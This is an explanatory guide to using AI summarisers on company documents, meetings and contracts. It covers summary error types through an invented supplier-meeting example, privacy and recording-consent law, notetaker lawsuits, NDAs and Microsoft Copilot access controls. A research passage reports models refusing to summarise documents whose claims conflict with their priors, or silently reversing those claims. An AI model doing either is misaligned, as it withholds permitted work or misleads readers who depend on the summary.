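# Using AI summaries of company documents, meetings and legal forms: errors, misplaced trust, confidentiality and checking

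## What a summariser does with company records and how it goes wrong

Automatic summarisation uses software to write a short version of a longer text or recording. For most of its history it was a research field that worked mainly on news articles. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, brought it into offices because they can shorten almost any text on request without special training for the task. Many companies now run a summariser, usually built on such a model, over their own records. Staff often read the summary and never open the source document, transcript or recording.

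The records fall into three groups. Internal documents are the reports, policies, project files and email threads that employees write for each other. For meetings, an AI notetaker joins or records the call, transcribes it and writes up the decisions and tasks. Contracts and forms create duties between the company and someone else, so replacing "must" with "may" can change what the company owes.

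### From source to summary

A language model needs text, so the software first has to extract it from the record. This is easy for a typed document. For a scanned form, the software must recognise characters in an image and work out which tick belongs to which box. For a meeting, speech recognition transcribes the words and another component identifies who spoke when. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested two such systems for the notetaking company Otter.ai. One used Gemini 3.1 Pro to identify speakers from voice samples and Gemini 3 Flash to transcribe and summarise. A word transcribed wrongly at this stage passes into every later step.

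Next the software may select passages. If a manager asks for a summary of everything the company has on one supplier, a search component picks out the passages that look relevant and gives only those to the model, so the summary cannot include anything the search misses. Some products also cut long texts into pieces, summarise each piece and then summarise the summaries. This is less necessary than it used to be, because current models can take in hundreds of pages at once. Where a product still does it, a promise on page 4 and its exception on page 37 can end up in different pieces.

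The model then writes the summary one word or part of a word at a time, and each choice depends on the source, the instructions and the text so far. Some products repeat this step. The test pipeline in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026), which imitates Cisco's Webex meeting product, sends each transcript through two prompts in turn. The writing step does not compare finished sentences with the source, so that takes a separate check, which a product may not have.

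### Copying and rewriting

An extractive summary copies sentences from the source. Nearly all current products instead write abstractive summaries, which put the content into new words. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) describes abstractive summaries as more prone to false statements, because paraphrasing can introduce them.

A copied sentence keeps its original names, figures and negations. When a model rewrites the sentence, it has to choose the subject, verb, tense and number again, and it can get any of them wrong. If it also merges two statements into one, it can get the connection between them wrong.

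Summaries that copy sentences word for word can also mislead. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people examine 1,600 such summaries of news articles and found a misleading feature in 30% of them. The most common problem was a word such as "he" or "that" separated from what it referred to. In one summary, a sentence beginning "That's why" explained an army expedition to collect rubbish on Mount Everest. The system had dropped the earlier sentences about the rubbish, so the expedition seemed to follow from the fact that most climbers never reach the top.

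Early abstractive systems did far worse. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) found unsupported content in more than 70% of one-sentence news summaries, but the models it tested are several generations old and the figure is of historical interest only. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to the present. It compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models with human writers on news, science and European legislation. Readers who did not know which summaries were which rated the human ones higher for faithfulness and informativeness, and the GPT and Claude ones higher for coherence. Newer models have come out since, and none of the material was a company's own. Still, the split means that smooth prose is poor evidence of accuracy, which matters to anyone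 who reads summaries at work. *HALoGEN* (2025) similarly found that grammatical mistakes were rare in language models' summaries, while wrong names and wrong verbs were common sources of error.

### A supplier meeting and its summary

An invented example illustrates these errors. Lindt buys components for a manufacturer, Shah looks after quality there, and Reyes sells for the supplier.

> Lindt asked what Reyes could do about the price, which stood at £4.80 a unit. Reyes said, "I could get to £4.60 if you commit to 50,000 a year. Payment same as the Leeds order." Lindt said, "I'd be inclined to take that, but finance hasn't seen it." Shah then turned to the cracked connectors in the March batch. "It isn't the coating," Reyes said. "We've ruled that out. You'll have a full report by the 14th." Shah said, "Then I want shipments from that line stopped until we've read it." Reyes said, "Understood.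 And please don't fit any of the March ones you still have." Lindt closed by saying they would discuss the price again on Thursday.

A summariser might turn this into the following.

> The supplier will lower the unit price from £4.80 to £4.60, with payment in 30 days, and Lindt accepted the offer. The supplier has traced the cracked connectors in the March batch to the coating and will send a full report by the 24th. Reyes offered to stop shipments from that line until the buyers have read it.

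It reads well, and it contains seven errors.

| Error | In the summary | In the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | Payment in 30 days | Payment as for the Leeds order |
| Wrong date | Report by the 24th | Report by the 14th |
| Wrong speaker | Reyes offered to stop shipments | Shah demanded it |
| Reversed negation | The coating caused the cracks | The coating did not cause them |
| Dropped condition | A price of £4.60 | £4.60 for 50,000 units a year |
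| Proposal reported as a decision | Lindt accepted the offer | Lindt leaned towards it, and finance had not seen it |
| Omission | Nothing | A request not to fit the remaining March connectors |

The dropped condition and the false decision both make the outcome sound firmer than it was. In a similar error from *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), which collected errors from summaries of council meetings and broadcast interviews, a judge whose ruling could allow students to graduate was summarised as having allowed it. Spoken doubt seems especially easy to lose. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese medical videos, condensing the transcripts tended to remove hedges equivalent to "maybe" and "I'd be inclined to", although the effect depended on how the researchers supplied the text to the model.

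Summaries of written sources also drop conditions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models broadened the conclusions, typically by turning a finding about a certain number of patients into a statement about patients in general. Across the abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly twice as high when the prompt asked for accuracy as when it simply asked for a summary. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, and all ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. A contract summary could contain the same kind of error if it left out that a clause applies "only to orders placed before June".

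Summaries can name the wrong speaker because people in meetings say "I" and "you", and the summary has to replace those words with names. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) treats this change of viewpoint as a source of errors that summaries of articles do not have. It also describes a subtler error, in which the summary presents something a speaker only claimed as if it had happened. Human annotators found this error in about a fifth of 192 summaries of conversations between people and a chatbot. A summary would make the same error if it turned Reyes's "we've ruled that out" into "testing has ruled out the coating", since nobody on the buyer's side has seen a test.

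A reversed negation can be a simple slip, as it is here, where losing one "isn't" is enough. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) report a less obvious cause in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what models learn in training in one version and conflicted with it in the other. Every model they tested reported the conflicting claims less faithfully. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported them faithfully 66.7% of the time, against about 99% for the claims that agreed. Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the conflicting documents on safety-related subjects, which a reader notices, but one version of Tulu 3, an open model, gave the opposite of the claim in 46.9% of cases with no sign of the change. The effect nearly disappeared on subjects where a model had no firm prior view, so it probably wouldn't occur with a denial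 about a connector coating. It might occur with an incident statement that goes against standard safety advice, but this is a guess, because the experiment did not include company records.

The omission is the most serious error in the example, because someone may now fit a cracked connector, and checking the summary's own sentences would not reveal the problem. A summary can also omit part of a point. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a committee that approves an extension through June 2026, where a summary might report the approval but leave out the date. Every summary has to leave something out, so how much it can omit is a matter of judgement. Ramnath and colleagues found that 73.4% of their summaries failed a strict standard, under which any missing detail counted as a failure. Under a looser standard, which only required the summary to acknowledge each turn of the conversation,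 29.7% failed, and the missing turns were most often in the middle.

### Contradicting the source and going beyond it

The date, the coating, the acceptance and the offer to stop shipments all contradict the transcript. The 30-day payment term could be true, since Reyes referred to the Leeds order, which may well have had 30-day terms, but the transcript does not confirm it. Maynez and colleagues named these two kinds of unsupported claim, and researchers still use their terms. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents what is in the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that is not there. The dropped condition is closer to an extrinsic hallucination, since leaving it out adds to what Reyes promised.

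*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should state openly which standard they have chosen. For summaries, it treats the source as the only authority and sorts each claim as true, false or unknown. In its worked example, a company reports revenue of $2.1 billion against expectations of $2.3 billion, and the summary describes this as beating expectations. That claim is false, whatever happened on the stock market. Under the same rule, the 30-day term is unknown, even if a colleague in accounts knows it is right.

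The difference matters because a reader can catch a contradiction by comparing the summary with the transcript, but has to find the Leeds order to check the payment term.

Additions of this sort tend to be plausible. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, found that GPT-4 and a smaller model often filled gaps with what the conversation hinted at. For example, two people argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and the summary calls Johnny "their son". About 38% of the errors in their sample were of this type, compared with 1% for an older system. The models are old now, but the pattern is still familiar. They also rightly point out that a guess about a family does little harm, while inferring from talk of blood sugar that a patient has diabetes could do a lot.

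### Why company records are a hard case

Outside researchers cannot test summarisers on confidential company records, so they rely on public ones. Cisco's evaluation covered 114 meetings, but its public release leaves out the transcripts and summaries of the 22 internal company meetings. Porada and colleagues list the main public collections, which include city council sessions, academic meetings and product design discussions, and note that some hide the speakers' identities or the names they mention. They generated 160 fictional organisations, with 570 hours of synthetic meetings and related emails, slides and calendars. Human judges could tell synthetic excerpts from real ones only 56% of the time, but the fictional records still contain only as much disorder as their designers built in.

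Company records also leave out what everyone present already knows. Nobody in the supplier meeting needs to explain the Leeds order or "that line". Ferracane and colleagues link this to an old observation in the philosophy of language, that cooperative speakers leave out what they assume their listeners know. A model that has only the transcript lacks this knowledge. When Porada and colleagues gave their systems the surrounding emails, slides and voice samples as well as the audio, the OpenAI system's recall of numbers rose from 68% to 88%, and the share of tasks with the right owner rose from 49% to 69%. For the Gemini system, the share with the right owner rose from 7% to 63%, probably in large part because it could now match voices to names. Letting the summariser read more of the company's files can therefore supply missing context, but it creates problems over access.

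People ask for summaries of meetings they did not attend and contracts they have not read, so the readers who depend most on a summary are often the least able to notice its errors. One of the 2020 news summaries called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London before he had held the office, and many British readers would have spotted the mistake. But a colleague who missed the supplier meeting has no memory of it to check "Lindt accepted the offer" against.

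### Misuse and misplaced trust

This leads to two different mistakes, which a company needs to keep apart. One is misuse, which means using a summary, even an error-free one, for a purpose it cannot serve. For example, if the report on the connectors never arrives and Lindt wants to hold Reyes to the date, Lindt needs to establish what Reyes said, and even a good paraphrase cannot do that. Or someone might read a summary of a contract, see no mention of a penalty for late delivery, and conclude that there is none. Summaries leave things out by design, so a missing detail is very weak evidence that the contract doesn't contain it.

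Misplaced trust is believing a summary more than its error rate warrants. A planner who wants the gist of the supplier meeting is right to read the summary, but wrong to enter £4.60 in next year's budget based on it alone. How much belief is too much depends on the error rate, and published rates vary widely. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) reports that under 1% of claims were unsupported or contradicted among the leading entries in a competition. In a study of Cisco's internal meetings, close to 30% of claims were inaccurate for three GPT models. The first study checked claims against the conversation itself, and the second against a reference list of the meeting's points. A purchasing department can't use either figure to decide how far to trust the notes of its own supplier calls.

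## Establishing that the records may be processed: personal data, recording consent, trade secrets and contracts

Before a company measures how often its summariser makes errors on supplier calls, it has to establish that it may put those calls into the summariser. This depends on five questions, and their order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the later questions pointless.

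1. Whose personal data does the record hold, and what legal basis does the company have for processing it?
2. If it is a recording, did the people on it have to agree, and did they?
3. Who owns the content, and what has the company promised about it?
4. What may the vendor do with the inputs, the transcript and the speakers' voices, and for how long?
5. Will anyone use the summary to make decisions about workers?

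A typed report on warehouse stock passes in a minute. A recorded call with another company can fail on every count.

### Personal data and the legal basis

In Europe, the main law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identifiable person. A transcript in which Reyes promises a report by the 14th is personal data because it records what Reyes said and agreed to do, while a supplier's price is not personal data.

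A company needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. Consent has to be freely given, and European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, so companies tend to rely on "legitimate interests" instead. The company has to name an interest, such as an accurate list of agreed actions, show that it needs the processing to achieve it, and weigh the interest against the effect on the people concerned. The second step is the hardest for meeting recordings. If somebody could type up four action points in five minutes, the company will struggle to argue that it needs an hour of audio on a vendor's servers. Whichever basis it uses, the company has to tell people what it is doing with their data.

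The GDPR gives data about health, religion and trade union membership stronger protection than other personal data, and forbids processing it unless a specific exception applies. Such data can come up unexpectedly in ordinary meetings, for instance when someone explains why a colleague is away. The GDPR also ties personal data to the purpose for which the company collected it, so a company cannot freely reuse old grievance interviews to try out a new summariser.

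A vendor that only follows the company's instructions is a "processor" and needs a written contract covering confidentiality, security, subcontractors and deletion. If it uses the data for its own purposes, such as training its models, it becomes a "controller" for that use and needs its own legal basis. American courts are debating a similar distinction.

### Consent to be recorded

The federal Wiretap Act allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents, and that party can be the one recording. About a dozen states, including California, Florida and Illinois, require everyone's agreement, at least for private conversations. A company can't avoid the stricter rule by operating from a laxer state. In 2006 the California Supreme Court applied California's law to a brokerage whose Georgia office had recorded calls with Californian clients. Some European countries are also strict.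 In Germany, recording a private conversation without permission is a crime. When people join a call from several places, the safe policy is to get everyone's agreement.

Consent to recording can be implied. Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* cites a 2023 California appeal that a caller lost partly because they had implicitly consented. How much the notice has to disclose is less clear. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a suit against SoundHound, whose voice software answers restaurant phones. A woman who called a Chipotle heard that the call "will be recorded". The complaint argues that this did not indicate that an outside AI company was receiving the call and using it for its own purposes. If that argument succeeds, a banner that mentions only recording will not disclose enough for many notetakers.

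Most of these suits depend on whether the vendor is the customer's tool, like a tape recorder, or an outsider listening in. California judges have used two tests. Under the "extension" test, the vendor is a tool unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Under the "capability" test, a vendor that could do so is an outsider, even if it never does. In August 2025, Judge Susan Illston applied the capability test and let a suit proceed against ConverseNow, which takes phone orders for restaurants including Domino's (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025).

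For meetings, the leading case is the Otter.ai litigation, which combines four class actions from August and September 2025. None of the plaintiffs was an Otter customer, according to UC Today's *When the Meeting Ended, Otter Kept Listening* (2026); they had been on calls where someone else used it. According to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), they allege that Otter's bot joined calls, recorded them, took screenshots, built voice profiles that identify speakers across meetings, and sent everything to Otter's servers, where the company used recordings and transcripts to train its models. Otter's privacy policy left customers to obtain consent from their co-workers, friends and other third parties. Otter argues that it merely provides a service to whoever turns the notetaker on, and that the plaintiffs suffered no concrete injury.

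In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee rejected most of that defence for now. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that the claims under the Wiretap Act, the California Invasion of Privacy Act and the Illinois biometric law go forward. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, but let the plaintiffs amend them. Some plaintiffs had not described their conversations in enough detail to show that they could expect privacy, and calling a conversation "sensitive" was not enough.

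In this ruling, the judge decided only that the complaint plausibly alleged that Otter acted as an eavesdropper, and Otter can still win on the facts. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) describes the ruling this way. Some accounts overstate it, including Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026), which says the court found that Otter acted as an eavesdropper.

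Granola, which faced a similar suit in July 2026, has a weaker argument that participants were notified, because its software records sound directly from the user's computer instead of sending a bot to the meeting. The complaint quotes its website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola can alert other participants with a chat message and a video watermark, but both are off by default. The federal claim still looks weak because the Granola user consents, which is enough under federal law unless the recording serves some further crime or tort. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) points out that the appeals court for the region requires a purpose beyond the recording itself. The California claims do not have this weakness.

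In July 2026 a court dismissed a suit over the Gemini features that Google built into Gmail, Chat and Meet. The plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini read, and they could switch the features off. They have since amended their complaint. A company that turns on an assistant for its own staff may therefore face less risk of this kind of suit than one that records outsiders.

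### Voiceprints

Notetakers often need to work out who said what, and one way is to turn each voice into a numerical profile and match it against samples. Tests by Porada and colleagues suggest that this helps summaries assign tasks to the right people, but the profile may be a voiceprint under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act.

Richards (2026), in *Zoom collected Illinois users' voiceprints without consent*, summarises what Illinois law requires. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must explain in writing why it wants the voiceprint and how long it will keep it, and then get the person's written permission. It also needs a retention policy, and consent before it shares the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one. A notice that the notetaker is on falls well short of these requirements, and the host cannot consent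 on behalf of the guests. Texas has a comparable law, but only its attorney general can enforce it.

Vendors dispute that ordinary transcription produces voiceprints. In May 2026 Microsoft asked a court to dismiss a suit by Illinois users of Teams, arguing that its routine transcription does not identify anyone personally, according to Law360's *Basich et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2026). The people suing Zoom tried to answer this sort of argument with an experiment. They recorded a meeting with Zoom's AI Companion, then gave the audio to Zoom's developer tool Scribe, along with short unlabelled samples of the participants' voices. They say Scribe matched each sample to the right person throughout the recording. This is strong evidence about Scribe, but it applies to AI Companion only if both use the same technology, as the plaintiffs say Zoom has stated.

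A company may still be liable for voice profiles that it never uses to identify anyone. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* draws that lesson from *Delgado v. Meta*, in which a court refused to end an Illinois claim before trial. Kimery's (2026) *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* reports that Meta won a separate Californian case in September 2026 because the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data. Meeting guests often have no such agreement with the vendor. Katelin Cruz, who is suing Fireflies.ai, says she joined an Illinois nonprofit's online meeting without ever opening a Fireflies account.

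| Vendor | Main claims | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Otter.ai | Federal and California wiretap laws, Illinois biometric law | Core claims allowed to proceed, August 2026 |
| Fireflies.ai (Cruz) | Illinois biometric law | Filed December 2025 |
| Microsoft Teams | Illinois biometric law | Motion to dismiss, May 2026 |
| Google Gemini | Unconsented access to private communications | Dismissed July 2026, then amended |
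| Granola | Federal and California wiretap laws, computer access law | Filed July 2026 |
| Zoom | Illinois biometric law | Filed September 2026 |

These suits target vendors, but a company that records a call in California without everyone's consent can also be liable, because the state's ban on secret recording applies to participants in a conversation as well as outsiders.

### Summaries that feed decisions about workers

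The EU AI Act treats as high-risk any AI system intended for recruitment, for decisions on promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or for monitoring and evaluating performance. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved the start date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. From then on, an employer using a high-risk system will have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it at work. Angene (2026), in *The Digital AI Omnibus*, advises employers to keep preparing.

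A general meeting summariser is not on the high-risk list, since its maker does not intend it for judging staff. But if a manager gives it a year of one-to-one meetings and asks who is underperforming, that is a listed use, and the company can take on the maker's duties as well as the user's. The Act exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks unless the system profiles people. On that reading, the high-risk rules probably don't cover a plain record of what both sides agreed at a disciplinary meeting, but they do cover a ranking of staff by their contributions in meetings.

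Employers in the EU are already banned from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025, so companies should look closely at any notetaker that offers a "sentiment" score. The GDPR, including its limits on decisions that a machine makes alone, also applies to all of these uses in the meantime.

### Trade secrets and other people's documents

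A trade secret is information that has value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Both US and EU law require such steps, and a company may fail to meet this requirement when staff upload documents. A secret keeps its protection when a company shares it with outsiders who have promised confidentiality, as companies routinely do with their accountants, but sharing it with someone who owes no such duty can end the protection, as the US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* in 1984.

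Whether uploading a formula or a price list endangers its trade secret protection depends heavily on the vendor's terms. If the vendor must keep the text confidential and may use it only to provide the service, the upload is probably harmless. If the terms let the vendor train on the text or show it to reviewers, a rival could argue in court that the owner didn't take reasonable steps to protect the secret. One careless upload by an employee may not end the protection, but a company that has a clear policy and blocks unapproved AI websites can more easily show that it took those steps.

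Models can also reproduce passages from their training text, although they are unlikely to reproduce a document that appears once among billions. A more certain problem is that data can't be removed after training, which Granola's own privacy policy acknowledges, according to Barnes & Thornburg. Granola anonymises the data first, which helps the people named in it, but removing Reyes's name from the supplier call would leave the £4.60 price and the cracked connectors in the text.

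Much of what companies want to summarise belongs to someone else. Under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a company typically promises to use the other side's information only for a stated purpose, to show it only to certain people, to limit copies, and to return or destroy everything on request. Each promise can conflict with a summariser:

- A software vendor may not be among the permitted recipients. Many agreements list employees, affiliates and professional advisers, and an AI vendor is none of these. Others include "contractors" or "service providers" if they accept equally strict terms.
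- Training a vendor's model is almost never part of the stated purpose.
- The summary contains the same confidential information, so the duty to destroy may reach it, along with copies in email and project software.
- If the vendor has already trained on the material, the company can't fully keep its promise to destroy it.

Copyright is less of an obstacle to the summary itself, because it protects wording but not facts and figures. But uploading a document makes a copy, which can infringe, and so can a summary that closely follows the original's phrasing and structure. The risk is mostly theoretical for an ordinary supplier letter. Paid market reports and technical standards need more care, because their licences often forbid sharing outside the subscribing company, and some exclude use with AI. EU law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, but rightholders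 can opt out of this for commercial uses.

### Consumer accounts and enterprise contracts

A vendor's rights to use a record usually depend more on the account than on the model, because the same model can be offered through a personal chatbot account and a negotiated company contract with very different terms. Vendors of personal accounts often reserve the right to train on conversations unless the user changes a setting. In 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer Claude accounts whether it could train on their chats, keeping those chats for up to five years if they agreed and 30 days if they did not. The change did not apply to its commercial customers. People may also read the text. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a September 2026 suit in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review conversations without consent.

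Some paid plans still allow the provider to train on customer data. Granola trains on anonymised data from both its free and business plans unless each user individually turns this off. It says it can't guarantee that it didn't use their data before they opted out, and guests without accounts have no setting to change.

Retention terms can be just as vague. Otter's policy was to keep data "as long as necessary" for its purposes. A separate passage listed training its AI among those purposes, so the plaintiffs say Otter could keep the data indefinitely. A buyer should therefore ask for a separate limit, in days, for audio, transcripts, summaries and voice profiles, because a vendor can delete the audio promptly and keep everything else.

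### Staff who use unapproved tools

A good contract does not protect records that staff put into a tool the contract doesn't cover. The best-known example is Samsung, which let its semiconductor staff use ChatGPT in 2023. Within weeks, employees had pasted in confidential source code, and one had submitted the transcript of an internal meeting to have minutes written. Samsung first limited the size of prompts and then banned such tools from company devices.

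Since then, AI notetakers have become harder to keep out of meetings. According to Barnes & Thornburg, an employee who clicks a sign-in button can give Otter access to their calendar, mail and chat, unless an administrator has blocked it. The notetaker then joins every meeting in the calendar, including ones the employee declined, and emails the other attendees, some of whom also sign up. Otter keeps what it has already captured even if the company later cuts off its access. The law firm advises companies to list the tools already in use, block unapproved applications and review the permissions staff have granted.

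Blocking has limits because small recorders now clip to a phone or fit in a pocket and upload the audio later. PYMNTS's *Your AI Notetaker Would Like a Word* (2026) notes that an employee can record a meeting without using the company's network or software. Guests can do the same. An approved tool that works well is probably more effective than another ban, because most people who paste a transcript into a chatbot just want the minutes done. For sensitive meetings, the host can also state at the start that nobody may record.

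### How far vendors' safeguards help

Vendors and their customers answer many of these objections by pointing to contractual bans on training with customer data, short retention, storage in a chosen region and models that run on the customer's own servers. These measures are improvements, but each leaves some of the five questions open.

A ban on training addresses the worst trade secret problem and removes one of the main reasons for calling the vendor an eavesdropper. Under the capability test, it also helps show that the vendor could not lawfully use the conversations for itself. But a ban that covers only "training" may still permit "service improvement" or the use of anonymised data. Banning training also does not count as anyone's consent to being recorded.

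Short retention limits what a breach can expose and makes it easier to keep a promise to destroy data. But in 2025 a New York court hearing a copyright case brought by newspapers ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The order did not cover Enterprise accounts. Short retention also makes summaries harder to check, because a company that deletes a transcript after a week has nothing left to compare the summary with.

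Regional storage helps with the GDPR's rules on sending data abroad, but the model may still process the data outside the region, and support staff elsewhere may be able to open it. The company needs to check both. American vendors may also have to produce data under a US court order wherever they store it.

Running a model on the company's own servers limits disclosure the most, because no outside vendor receives the records. This can resolve the question of who may receive them under an NDA. The company still needs a legal basis for processing personal data and consent to record. If the software creates voiceprints, the company is collecting them itself.

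### A recorded supplier call under an NDA

Suppose the supplier meeting from the previous section is a video call under an NDA. Lindt joins from Manchester, Shah from the manufacturer's plant in Cork, and Reyes from Chicago. The agreement lets each side share the other's information with employees and professional advisers who need it for the deal. Each side must destroy that information on request, and any change to the agreement needs a signature. Lindt wants an outside vendor's notetaker to write up the call.

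The GDPR applies because Shah is in Ireland, and a very similar UK law covers Lindt. The manufacturer relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis and has recorded why handwritten notes have not been good enough for technical calls. In the invitation, it names the notetaker's vendor, explains what is kept and for how long, and offers to hold the call without the notetaker.

Illinois bars secret recording of private conversations without everyone's consent. Lindt therefore asks for permission at the start of the meeting and turns on the notetaker only after Reyes says yes. That answer is not written permission for a voiceprint. The manufacturer could send Reyes a form, but instead it turns off voice recognition and has the tool label speakers by the account each person joined from. This works while all three are on separate connections. If Lindt and Shah shared a room microphone, the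 summary would be more likely to attribute their remarks to the wrong person.

The NDA is harder to satisfy, because the £4.60 offer and the explanation of the cracked connectors are the supplier's confidential information, and the notetaker's vendor is neither an employee nor an adviser. Reyes's agreement on the call probably doesn't fix this, since it isn't a signed change and a salesperson may not have the authority to make one. The purchasing department therefore has the supplier sign a short amendment before the call. It adds the vendor as a permitted recipient, on condition that the vendor does not train on or otherwise reuse the material and deletes it within 30 days. The manufacturer also checks that its own contract with the vendor contains the same terms, because otherwise it would be promising something it can't enforce.

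The call is about prices and parts, so the AI Act's rules on workers do not apply unless someone later uses the transcript to assess Shah's performance. If the supplier asks for its information back, the manufacturer has to find the transcript, the summary, and any copies in email or the purchasing system. If the supplier refuses the amendment, Shah can take notes by hand, but pasting them into the same vendor's summariser would still disclose the information to an outsider.

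## Limiting what the summariser can read, who receives the summary and who can influence it

A notetaker records only the calls it joins, but an assistant built into office software can read much more. Suppose Lindt asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, to summarise everything the company has on Reyes's firm. Copilot searches the company's documents, emails, calendars, chats and meeting records, and Microsoft says it can draw on whatever Lindt's account has permission to view. Gemini follows the same principle in Google's office software.

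### Files that nobody used to find

Many companies give staff access to far more than they need, usually by accident. For example, someone shares a folder with the whole company because that is quicker than listing twelve names, and nobody outside the team comes across it. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) calls this "security by obscurity".

An assistant that searches everything makes overshared files easy to find. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* describes a site with sensitive HR documents that is open to "Everyone except external users". People may not notice the site while they have to navigate to it by hand, but Copilot will bring up its contents when someone asks a matching question. Microsoft calls such oversharing the largest data security risk in introducing Copilot. An intruder who takes over one employee's account can search the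 same way.

Early Copilot customers found that it could let employees read HR documents. A press report from late 2024, excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents*, blamed IT departments that had chosen settings such as "allow all" for HR software. It is hard to say how often this happens now. Concentric AI, a data security vendor, found that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025), but that figure includes access by people who were allowed to see the records.

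A summary can also hide where a sentence came from. If a memo about replacing Reyes's firm is in a folder that everyone can open, a line from it may end up in Lindt's summary, and Lindt may forward the summary to Reyes without knowing the line came from that memo.

### What each control blocks

Only a permission review deals with the cause. Microsoft's tools can list sites that are open to the whole company, have no owner or hold unlabelled documents. Site owners then have to remove access people don't need, and repeat this because staff keep creating sharing links and joining groups.

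A review of a large company takes time, so Microsoft offers two stopgaps for SharePoint, its file-sharing system. One is an allow-list, which limits company-wide search and Copilot to up to 100 chosen sites. The other hides chosen sites from both. Neither changes who can open a file. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that hiding too much makes Copilot's answers inaccurate or incomplete. A summary of the supplier's record could then leave out the quality complaints because they are on a hidden site.

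Sensitivity labels are tags such as "Confidential" that staff or software attach to a file or email. A label without encryption does not by itself stop Copilot from using the content. A label that encrypts the file can also limit what each person may do with it. Microsoft says that if an employee may view a file but not copy from it, Copilot will give them a link to the file but not a summary. The company can separately set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that bars Copilot from using the content of anything with a given label. Copilot may still cite the item, so a revealing title can still appear.

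| Control | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission review | Access by people who don't need the file, with or without AI | Anything staff share after the review |
| Allow-list of sites | Searches of most other SharePoint sites | Sites the user often visits, files the user has opened or received directly, emails and chats |
| Hidden sites | Searches of those sites | Documents the user has open, and personal OneDrive folders |
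| Encryption without the right to copy | Summaries for people who may only view the file | Summaries for whoever encrypted it |
| DLP rule for a label | Use of the labelled item's content | Calendar invitations and emails sent before 2025 |
| Double key encryption | All use by Copilot | Nothing, but Copilot can't help with these files at all |

The details of these controls change often. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026), a hidden file could still turn up until mid-2026 if the user had recently opened it, and Microsoft has since moved to close that gap. DLP rules for Copilot originally covered only files in Microsoft's cloud. In February, Microsoft announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) that the rules would extend to files on laptops, and it was still revising the schedule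 in June.

Microsoft says that Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats, so a summary of a confidential meeting does not inherit the meeting's label. Files also don't inherit a label applied to the whole site or team that holds them. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules, which companies use to catch sensitive text, don't scan files uploaded directly into a prompt.

Hidden sites and DLP rules both leave files in the search index, because legal searches and retention rules need them there. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) explains that a flag marks these files for Copilot to ignore. The protection therefore depends on Copilot's code excluding the flagged files every time.

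### The Copilot Chat failure of early 2026

In early 2026 that code failed. Copilot Chat, which answers questions from a company's own data, summarised emails labelled "Confidential" at companies whose DLP rules should have prevented it. The fault, which Microsoft tracked as CW1226324, affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders and apparently no others. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out that sent messages presumably include whole threads, so the fault may have exposed incoming emails too.

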